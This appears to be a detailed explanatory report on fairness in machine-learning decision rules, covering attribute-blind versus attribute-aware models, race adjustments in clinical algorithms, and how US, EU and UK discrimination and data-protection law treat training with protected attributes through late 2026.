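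A monotonicity constraint requires that more of a good qualification never lowers an applicant's chances, all else being equal. Suppose applicants with ten years of experience succeed slightly more often than those with eight, but nearly all of them are men, while most of those with eight years are women. Under a tight cap on the gap between men and women, a blind rule might hire people with eight years and reject people with ten. Monotonicity rules this out, but the employer then has to narrow the gap in a less efficient way. Monotonicity also doesn't prevent a rule from using hair length. The best blind rule in the table already satisfies the constraint, because among people with the same hair length it treats longer experience at least as well as shorter experience.

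Other methods train a network whose internal features contain no information about the attribute. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their findings to apply to such networks, but say that these methods typically lose more accuracy. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) found that, among the methods that intervene during training, one of this kind had the lowest accuracy on every dataset. Removing information about the attribute can also remove useful information closely related to it.

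### The case for using the attribute openly

Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave a different account of equal treatment in *Fairness through Awareness* (2012). They require that people who are similar with respect to the task get similar decisions. If *f*(*u*) is the probability of approving person *u*, and *d*(*u*, *v*) measures how different two people are for the purposes of the decision, then for every pair

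$$|f(u)-f(v)|\le d(u,v).$$

The measure *d* may use the protected attribute, because the same record can mean different things in different groups. For example, a gap in employment may be a worse sign for someone from a group where few people take parental leave. A blind rule must treat the gap the same way for everyone. Agreeing on the measure is difficult, since people who disagree about a decision will often disagree about who is similar.

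*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines a model that predicts colorectal cancer. Family history is an important predictor, but the quality of family history records differs by race. Adding race to the model improved its predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the group it classed as high-risk. A model that ignored race would treat the less reliable records as if they were as reliable as the others.

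In diabetes screening, a model that excludes race underestimates the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients, according to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023). For one hypothetical patient, it estimates a risk of 1.9%, although only 1.3% of similar patients have diabetes. A model that includes race correctly estimates a low risk for this patient, so screening is not recommended.

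Better estimates do not always make much practical difference. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) also finds that race-aware estimates are much better calibrated, meaning they match observed diabetes rates more closely, but that using them brings only limited net benefit. A better estimate helps only if it changes the decision, and this happens mainly for patients near the screening cut-off, for whom the benefits and drawbacks of screening are nearly equal.

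Lipton and colleagues add that policymakers can reason about separate cut-offs more easily than about the settings of a constrained learning algorithm. Separate cut-offs also leave the estimated probabilities unchanged, whereas a constraint in training distorts them and makes it unclear what the resulting scores mean.

### Objections from medicine

At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), and a movement to reconsider them has been growing since 2019. Its best-known target is a formula that estimates kidney function from blood creatinine levels. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that the formula raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle mass. This made their kidneys appear healthier than they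 were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. A national task force later removed race from the formula.

Critics also object to race-based scores in general because of concerns that they judge individuals by the average of their group and make a social category look biological, as *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes. The same paper reports the opposing concern that leaving race out could reduce accuracy for everyone and especially disadvantage minority patients.

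The economist Charles Manski and colleagues dispute several of these objections. As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts, they question the argument that because race is a social concept, it should not be a predictor. A social category can still help predict a patient's risk, because social conditions affect health. This answers the objection about biology, but a patient may still reasonably resent being classified by race.

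Removing race does not make a score neutral. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that selected patients for a care programme without using race. The algorithm measured need by past health care use. Black patients faced barriers to care and had used less of it, so they were less likely to enter the programme even when they were sicker.

Lung function tests raise a similar problem. Doctors compare a patient's result with a reference value, and newer equations use one average across races instead of a separate value for each. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* calculates that, in US survey data from 2007 to 2012, using such an equation amounts to assuming that social conditions caused 62% of the difference in lung function between Black and White people. This figure results from the averaging, and nobody chose it for medical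 reasons.

The medical argument for using the attribute applies only partly to lending and hiring. A patient generally benefits from an accurate estimate of risk, whether it is high or low. A loan applicant usually wants approval even if the estimate is wrong, and an employer with a fixed number of jobs can give one to a woman only by refusing someone else. Using the attribute to make predictions more accurate here helps some applicants and hurts others, so accuracy alone cannot justify using it.

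## How discrimination law regards training with a protected attribute

An employer that trains a hiring rule to limit the gap in outcomes between men and women deliberately changes who gets hired. US law gives employers a reason to do this, because a rule that shuts out one group can be unlawful even if nobody intended harm. But the law also forbids employers to reject anyone because of sex. Legal scholars disagree about whether using sex in training violates that ban if the finished rule does not take sex as an input.

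### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, forbids employers from refusing to hire any individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". An applicant who claims disparate treatment under this provision must prove intent, but not hostility. Harned and Wallach (2020) explain in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* that race also need not be the only reason for the decision. Employers rarely admit that race was a reason, so courts often infer it in steps. The applicant points to a similar person of another race whom the employer treated better, the employer gives a non-discriminatory reason, and the applicant tries to show that this reason is a pretext.

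The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without proof that the company intended to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*).

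Under the 1991 text, a plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

The employer in the earlier example has 100 male and 100 female applicants and hires everyone with long experience, 60 men and 40 women. The women's hiring rate is 67% of the men's, well below the 80% guideline, so the employer might have to defend its rule. Under the best blind rule with a 10-point gap, the employer hires 48 men and 38 women, a ratio of 79%, still just below the guideline.

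The guideline is only a rule of thumb for spotting possible violations. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), a law review article, treats discrimination law as a side constraint on decisions rather than a source of a fairness measure to optimize. An employer can lawfully use a rule that produces unequal hiring rates if it justifies the rule, but it can break the law by treating individuals differently to make the rates equal.

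The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on the basis of race, sex, marital status, age and several other characteristics. Unlike Title VII, it has no provision on disparate impact, and for decades that doctrine rested on Regulation B, which implements the Act. But the Act lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. A US lender may therefore apply an attribute-aware rule based on age to young borrowers, but not one based on race or sex.

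### The ban on adjusting test scores

The 1991 amendments also added section 703(l) to Title VII. It bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-off scores, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic, even to remove a disparity.

Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) traces this ban to the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the Department of Labor used to refer people to jobs. The department converted raw scores into percentiles within each racial group and based referrals on those percentiles. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd.

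Bent argues that section 703(l) covers only tests, since Congress used broader terms such as "employment practice" elsewhere in the statute. On his reading, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could require a 3.0 school grade average from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants, because grades are not a test that the employer gives. Likewise, a model that predicts performance from application records may not count as a test.

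An employer can also defend an attribute-blind rule on the ground that it scores everyone in the same way and applies the same cut-off to everyone with the same features, without adjusting anyone's score by group. Methods that edit each applicant's features according to race are more open to legal challenge. Bent compares one such method to the score adjustments that Congress banned.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

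The most important case on the conflict between the two doctrines arose in New Haven, Connecticut. The city's fire department gave exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain, and many candidates studied for months. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. Of the nine eligible for captain, seven were white and two Hispanic. The city refused to certify the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and several firefighters who had passed sued.

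In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. The city had rejected the exam results because the higher scorers were white, which was disparate treatment even if its aim was benevolent. It could have justified this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that certifying the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. A statistical disparity alone was not enough, because the city might have defended the exams as job-related.

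The Court also wrote in *Ricci* that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. Both sides of the debate about training rely on the case, but one stresses this passage and the other stresses the holding.

### The disputed question

A developer might use group data to choose among rules that don't take the protected attribute as input, then apply the chosen rule to every applicant. The legal question is whether the choice of rule, or any later decision under it, is an adverse action because of an individual's race or sex.

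The employer's best blind rule shows why the answer is unclear. Under this rule, the employer holds a lottery among the 56 short-haired applicants with long experience and rejects a quarter of them, on average 12 men and 2 women. Suppose one of the rejected men sues. A woman with the same record would have faced the same one-in-four chance of rejection, but the man would have got the job if the employer had trained without the limit on the gap.

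Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) found no case law on this exact point and called the status of automated methods of this kind "quite uncertain". No court appears to have settled it since.

### The argument that this is lawful test design

Kim argues that we should ask whether a method discriminates at all before asking whether affirmative action law can justify it. Applied to training, the argument has three premises:

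1. Title VII forbids adverse decisions about individuals because of race or sex, but not every use of information about groups.
2. Choosing a rule for future applicants is not a decision about any individual.
3. The chosen rule applies the same criteria to everyone.

For the first premise, Kim cites *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool and then hired a woman. The wider search had probably reduced the male plaintiff's chances, but the appeals court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people was not a harm the law recognizes. Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that the law restricts the use of protected traits less than many people assume. According to Kim, Hellman distinguishes using racial information from collecting it, which is not by itself disparate treatment.

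The second premise depends on a narrow reading of *Ricci*. Kim reads the case as protecting firefighters who had relied on an announced exam. On this reading, applicants have no comparable claim to the model an employer used last year, so the employer may change the model for future applicants.

Harned and Wallach defend the third premise. They call training-only use of race the "Goldilocks" solution, between removing race altogether and using it in decisions. They compare it to lawful auditing, such as the workforce reports that employers with 100 or more employees must file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Both consider race to prevent bias, though auditors do it after decisions are made rather than before. Harned and Wallach also think a plaintiff would struggle to show pretext, because the employer fixed its rule in advance and applied it consistently.

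The comparison with auditing is weaker than its proponents suggest, because a limit on the gap between groups changes who gets a job and a workforce report does not. A better comparison is with an employer that audits several draft hiring rules and adopts the one with the smallest gap.

### The argument that this is race-conscious selection

Bent reaches the opposite conclusion about an employer that trains under a race-aware constraint. His argument also has three premises:

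1. A person who tells an algorithm to limit a racial gap acts intentionally and on the basis of race, however good the aim.
2. The constraint causes some applicants to lose jobs.
3. An intentional, race-based act that costs someone a job is disparate treatment unless the employer has a legal justification.

*Ricci* supports the first premise, since New Haven's good intentions did not help it. To test the second, Bent proposes an experiment in which a rejected applicant obtains the code and data through litigation, removes the constraint and runs the program again. If the program now recommends hiring the applicant, the constraint caused the rejection.

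Bent then looks for a justification. He thinks the "strong basis in evidence" defence will probably fail, because an employer can usually argue that an unconstrained model built to predict job performance is job-related. *Ricci*'s passage on test design would allow an employer to discard a biased model or change the weights of a test for everyone, but he doubts that it covers a mathematical constraint calculated from race.

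Bent considers affirmative action the most promising defence. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed voluntary plans that address a manifest imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, do not unnecessarily harm other workers' interests, and do not maintain a fixed balance permanently. He would extend this defence to employers whose tests show that a model trained without a fairness constraint would probably produce a large disparity.

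In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) also expected courts to treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". They considered such methods incompatible with the Supreme Court's university admissions cases, in which the Court required individual consideration and barred fixed numerical weights for race. They looked instead to government contracting cases, in which courts have accepted some race-based remedies for past discrimination.

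### What the disagreement turns on

The two sides disagree about what to change when testing whether a protected attribute caused a decision. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the Title VII test for causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. A blind rule still rejects the man if we change only his recorded sex, but he gets the job if we remove the constraint, as Bent suggests. The statute refers to "such individual's" sex, which favours changing the applicant's sex. However, the firefighters in *Ricci* won because of how the city reacted to the racial pattern in the results, and Bent's experiment better captures that kind of reaction.

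Kim rejects both tests for algorithms. She argues that the relevant comparison is with what the designers would have done without considering race, and that no single model represents this. Designers choose among datasets, features and methods, and removing one person from the training data can change the result for someone else.

This objection is strongest for borderline applicants. A court could also compare many training runs instead of two. If an applicant got the job in 95 of 100 runs without the constraint and in 5 of 100 with it, random variation would not explain the difference. Kim also replies that, as in the recruitment cases, a lower chance of success is not in itself disparate treatment. But an employer that advertises more widely still judges everyone on their qualifications, while the employer in the example rejects people with long experience because they have short hair.

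Harned and Wallach concede in a footnote that if a rule distinguishes two applicants by a feature that is irrelevant to the job and stands in for race, this looks like disparate treatment "in two steps rather than one". The employer would then need an affirmative action defence and would gain no legal advantage from the rule's blindness to race. They warn against feeding every available feature into the model, which computer scientists often recommend because extra proxies let a blind rule narrow the gap between groups with fewer errors.

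According to Kim, a model is harder to defend legally if its designers seem to want proportional outcomes for their own sake, and easier to defend if they can give a substantive reason for each choice, such as dropping a feature because its data are unreliable. By this standard, a demographic parity constraint is among the riskiest choices. An equal opportunity constraint seems easier to defend, because the employer can explain it as finding good workers equally reliably in each group.

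Other scholars question the law's focus on inputs. Talia Gillis, in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), argues that regulators should test what credit models do instead of checking which inputs they use. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), distinguish the algorithm that trains a model from the one that screens people. They want developers to keep records of their training choices, which would make Bent's experiment easier to run.

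### Neutral rules chosen for their group effects

The closest ruling is *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), in which a federal appeals court upheld a county's choice of which sections of a paper exam to score. In 1994, Nassau County, New York, gave a 25-section test to more than 25,000 police applicants. Its advisers compared combinations of sections and chose nine that predicted performance adequately with less adverse effect on Black candidates. The county then scored everyone on those nine. The court held that designing a neutral test to reduce a disparity was not a racial classification, and that the county had not violated section 703(l), since it scored all candidates alike.

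The county did by hand much of what a constrained learner does when it used group data to choose among blind scoring rules. But its advisers chose among sections of a job test, whereas a learner might give weight to a trait such as hair length. The decision also came before *Ricci* and binds only courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) has made courts more suspicious of racial aims. The Supreme Court held that the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and Title VI, which bans race discrimination by recipients of federal funds. It found that the programmes' goals were too vague for courts to measure, and that the programmes used race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no logical end point. Universities may still consider what applicants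 write about how race has affected their lives.

The ruling does not directly govern private employers or lenders, and it did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*. But Justice Gorsuch's concurring opinion noted that Title VI and Title VII use nearly identical language, so the affirmative action defence is less secure than when Bent wrote. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that plaintiffs from majority groups do not need extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim, so the rejected man would face the same standard as a woman.

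Harvard and North Carolina considered each applicant's own race, so the ruling left open whether an institution may choose neutral criteria for their racial effects, though the majority warned universities not to do indirectly what it had forbidden them to do directly. Lower courts have so far allowed such criteria. A selective public high school in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the top students at each middle school, partly to increase diversity. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

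### Constraints, comparisons and separate thresholds

A developer can reduce a gap between groups by training under a constraint, by choosing among finished models, or by setting a separate threshold for each group, and these methods carry different legal risks.

| Practice | Where group data enter | Main legal risk | Closest ruling or official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing finished models | The developer measures each model's gap and picks one | The choice had a racial or sex-based aim | *Hayden* upheld a similar choice of exam sections |
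| Training under a constraint | The algorithm uses them to set the rule's weights | The rule may rely on irrelevant proxies or resemble a quota | No court ruling; examiners used such methods to find alternatives |
| Separate thresholds | The rule uses each applicant's group | Applicants with the same record get different answers | Section 703(l) bans them for employment tests |

In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), a federal appeals court held that section 703(l)'s ban on separate thresholds applies even to an employer with a valid affirmative action plan. Physical tests can be an exception. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), another appeals court allowed the FBI to require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees if the standards were equally demanding. Hellman also distinguishes separate thresholds from separate "tracks", in which an algorithm uses race to decide how to weigh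 other information. She argues that such tracks can involve a racial classification without disparate treatment.

The usual way to look for a less discriminatory alternative is to compare finished models. Suppose three credit models are equally accurate, but their approval rates differ between groups by 12, 9 and 5 percentage points. A lender that knows this and picks the model with the 12-point gap would struggle to justify the gap as necessary. It could choose the model with the 5-point gap without applying a separate standard to anyone.

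Constrained training often produces the candidates for such a comparison, as grid search does. Bent notes that a group constraint could be described as a very fast version of the lawful procedure of trying a neutral rule, measuring its gap, rejecting it and trying the next, but that a court might instead view the constraint as a quota.

In January 2025, the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had used open-source debiasing software to build alternatives to lenders' credit models. Some of these alternatives seemed to reduce disparities substantially with comparable accuracy, and the Bureau told the lenders to look for such alternatives themselves. The Bureau was supervising the lenders under disparate impact law and did not rule that the methods avoid disparate treatment.

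The law has not settled how much accuracy an employer or lender must give up for a smaller gap. Bent suggests that a less accurate model may not count as "equally valid". For the lender with 200 applicants, capping the gap at 10 points raises the error rate of the best blind rule from 27.5% to 35.5%. A court would probably not require such a large loss of accuracy, but it might require a model that halves the gap and is only a tenth of a point less accurate.

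### US enforcement as of December 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), this liability violates equal treatment because it pushes organisations to rebalance outcomes along racial lines. The order told agencies to make enforcement a lower priority. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, it also pushed them to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements and injunctions.

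An executive order cannot repeal the disparate impact provisions of Title VII, so private plaintiffs can still sue under them. But federal agencies have largely stopped using the doctrine. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining for disparate impact in July 2025. The EEOC moved to close its pending disparate impact charges by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact regulations under Title VI.

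The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B in November 2025. It issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, largely as proposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It removes the "effects test" and limits special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders serve disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies for these programmes, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

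The Bureau bases its argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, concluding that "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact.

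Disparate treatment remains unlawful, and the Justice Department has interpreted it broadly. In July 2025, it warned recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria can be unlawful proxies if an organisation chooses them to favour or disfavour people by race or sex. The warning was non-binding guidance, and its examples included requirements such as "lived experience" but not machine learning. Still, a lender that chose features or weights to raise one group's approval rate would have reason to worry that this could be treated as disparate treatment.

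Several states have moved in the opposite direction:

- California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. They make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case.
- New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, covering employment, housing and credit among other areas.
- New York wrote disparate impact liability for employers into its Human Rights Law in the same month.
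- Illinois has, since January 2026, barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.

State officials have also enforced existing law. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact and that its use of the average loan default rate at an applicant's college disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

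These state rules may face a federal challenge. The April 2025 order also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

### How weaker impact liability changes the incentive

When regulators enforce both disparate impact and disparate treatment law, a lender with a large gap in approval rates between groups can reduce its risk of an impact claim by training under a fairness constraint, but doing so adds some risk of a treatment claim. If federal agencies stop bringing impact claims, the constraint protects the lender less, while the risk of a treatment claim stays the same.

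The lender may also lose a defence. *Ricci* allows an employer to take some race-based action if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. If the Bureau has read the credit statute correctly, a lender that offers car loans or credit cards has no such federal liability to avoid, so it could not make a similar argument. Mortgage lenders still face federal disparate-impact liability, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims. Employers face it too, because Title VII itself provides for them.

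Records of testing also become riskier. If a memo shows that a developer measured an approval gap and retrained the model to narrow it, a lender can use the memo to answer a disparate-impact claim, but a plaintiff can use it as evidence of intent in a disparate-treatment case. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the lender to delete the attribute and never measure the gap.

In 2019, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a defence against disparate impact claims for housing algorithms that did not use protected characteristics or close proxies for them, but it left the defence out of the final rule. The defence would have encouraged developers to remove these inputs even when doing so left most of the disparity in place, as it did in the census income experiment.

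Companies still have several reasons to test their models. A national lender may prefer one model that satisfies the strictest state's law to a different model for each state. Borrowers have up to five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long enough for a new administration to reverse the Bureau's rule. Private plaintiffs also continue to bring employment claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a nationwide claim to proceed in 2025 on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who say the company's screening software disadvantaged them.

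US lenders now face the least legal risk when they test and adjust their models for reasons that do not depend on group proportions. They can look for unreliable data, features with no plausible link to repayment, and groups for which the model predicts poorly. Fixing these problems often narrows the gaps between groups too, but does not ensure that they fall within a chosen limit.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

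EU and UK law draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. An employer generally cannot justify it unless it is based on age or falls under a specific exception. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

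Good motives do not excuse direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the UK's highest court held that it had discriminated directly, because Mr James would not have had to pay if he had been a woman.

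This test favours a blind rule, since changing an applicant's sex alone never changes its output. But the Court of Justice of the European Union has also looked at why an organisation adopted a neutral practice. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, out of residents' reach. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons relating to ethnic origin. It also allowed a claim by a shopkeeper who was not Roma but suffered the same disadvantage. By analogy, a short-haired woman might complain about a rule that penalises short hair because most men have it.

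The insurance case *Test-Achats* (2011) concerned open use of a protected attribute. An EU directive banned sex-based differences in premiums but let member states allow them where data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. The Court struck down this exception, with effect from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. After that date, insurers could no longer charge a man more for car insurance on the grounds that men on average cause more costly accidents.

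The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment still allow insurers to collect information on sex and use it to estimate the total risk of their portfolio, but not to set individual prices. Insurers may also use factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if these are risk factors in their own right. The guidelines do not address using data on sex to set a model's weight on engine size.

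### Positive action

If a European court found that constrained training treats people differently by sex, the developer could try to defend it as positive action, the European term for measures that help a disadvantaged group. The limits on positive action are strict in employment. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex. Earlier cases had allowed employers to prefer the under-represented sex when candidates were equally qualified, provided that they still considered individual circumstances.

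The UK's Equality Act 2010 has a similar tie-break rule for recruitment and promotion, and it does not allow an employer to favour a group as a general policy. A constraint that moves less qualified applicants ahead of better-qualified ones would not satisfy this rule. A lender has more freedom, because the Act allows other organisations to take any proportionate step to overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic.

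Public bodies in Britain also have a duty to consider equality when they make decisions. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A British public body can therefore break the law by not measuring how its software affects different groups.

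### Can an algorithm discriminate directly?

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that an algorithm can discriminate directly if it uses a criterion inseparable from a protected characteristic, as pension age was from sex in the *James* case, or if it reproduces the prejudice of the people whose past decisions it learned from. This challenges the assumption of many European scholars that biased algorithms usually discriminate indirectly, because they apply neutral criteria to everyone. The classification matters because an organisation could not defend a directly discriminatory algorithm as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

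Their argument applies most clearly to a model that has learned an almost perfect substitute for sex, whether or not it was trained under a fairness constraint. A looser proxy such as hair length does not correspond exactly to sex, so a court would more likely treat its use as indirect discrimination. Under *CHEZ*, the designer's purpose could still make it direct discrimination. An employer that used hair length only to change the ratio of men to women would have chosen it for a reason relating to sex, and under *James* its good intentions would probably not be a defence.

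## Obtaining the protected attribute for training

A lender can train a classifier with a protected attribute only if it has the attribute on record, and separate laws restrict collecting and processing such data. US credit law mostly bars lenders from asking about race or sex. European data protection law restricts the processing of certain attributes, including ethnicity, regardless of how an organisation obtains them.

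| Attribute | US car loan or credit card | US loan to buy or refinance a main home | EU lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | May not ask, with narrow exceptions | Must ask | May not process it without a specific exception |
| Sex | May not ask, with narrow exceptions | Must ask | Ordinary data protection rules |
| Age | May ask | Must ask | Ordinary data protection rules |

### The US ban on asking

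The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of Regulation B, prohibits a creditor from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction. Age is not on the list. A form may invite applicants to choose a title such as Ms or Mr if it tells them that this is optional, so a lender may have a partial record of applicants' sex.

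For loans to buy or refinance a main home, by contrast, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires the lender to request ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Applicants may decline, in which case the lender notes their ethnicity, race and sex as far as it can from appearance or surname. If an applicant returns a postal form with the answers left blank, the lender need not ask again. Mortgage records therefore contain applicants' own answers, employees' guesses and blanks.

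The lender must also tell applicants that the government wants this information to monitor compliance with discrimination law. Training a credit model is a different purpose, and the regulation does not clearly allow or forbid using the information for it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, a creditor may use prohibited information from its files in evaluating applications only where another section of the regulation permits it. A blind rule does not use the attribute to evaluate new applications, but its weights depend partly on past applicants' race. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) states flatly that US law prevents the use of race even in developing credit models.

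For other kinds of credit, a lender can ask applicants about race or sex as part of a self-test. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) created this exception while keeping the general ban on asking. The lender must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is checking its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that it may not discriminate because of their answer or refusal.

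Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a self-test must be designed and used specifically to check compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it must produce information that loan files do not contain. A survey of applicants' race could qualify, though collecting the same data to train a new credit model probably would not. However, if a self-test finds a likely violation, the lender must correct the cause to keep the results confidential. Retraining the model might count as a correction, but the regulation does not address this case.

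The April 2026 changes to Regulation B kept the ban on asking but cast doubt on this route. The regulation now states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). On that reading, an approval gap alone does not violate the Act, so a survey designed only to measure the gap may not count as a test of compliance. Lenders may also ask about race or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme, but new limits on these programmes narrow that exception. Two non-profits challenged the changes in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

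Lenders to small businesses must start collecting information about applicants, including the race and ethnicity of owners in broad categories, on 1 January 2028 under the narrowed rule described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

### Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from collecting, storing, analysing or otherwise processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify people, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender that wants to limit the gap between men and women needs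 to meet only the regulation's ordinary requirements.

One exception is explicit consent. People must be free to refuse, which is doubtful when they are applying for a job or a loan. They can also withdraw their consent later. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would bias any gap between groups that the lender measures.

Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, provides one in its Data Protection Act 2018. The Act lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, but not to make decisions about a particular person. This distinction resembles the one between training and prediction, although it is unclear whether training a model counts as monitoring.

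A lender can't avoid Article 9's ban by estimating a protected attribute instead of collecting it. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that the ban covers data that could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, such as the name of a partner. By the same reasoning, a lender that estimates ethnicity from surnames is processing data on ethnicity.

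### The AI Act's exception for correcting bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contained its own exception, Article 10(5), which let developers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, enacted changes that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. It replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which has been in force since late July. The regulation's preamble describes correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which links Article 4a to the corresponding exception in the GDPR.

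Article 4a extends the exception in its predecessor, Article 10(5), to "deployers", such as a bank that buys a credit model, and to providers of AI systems that are not high-risk. In these new cases, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A lender that wanted to narrow a gap it could lawfully justify might therefore not qualify.

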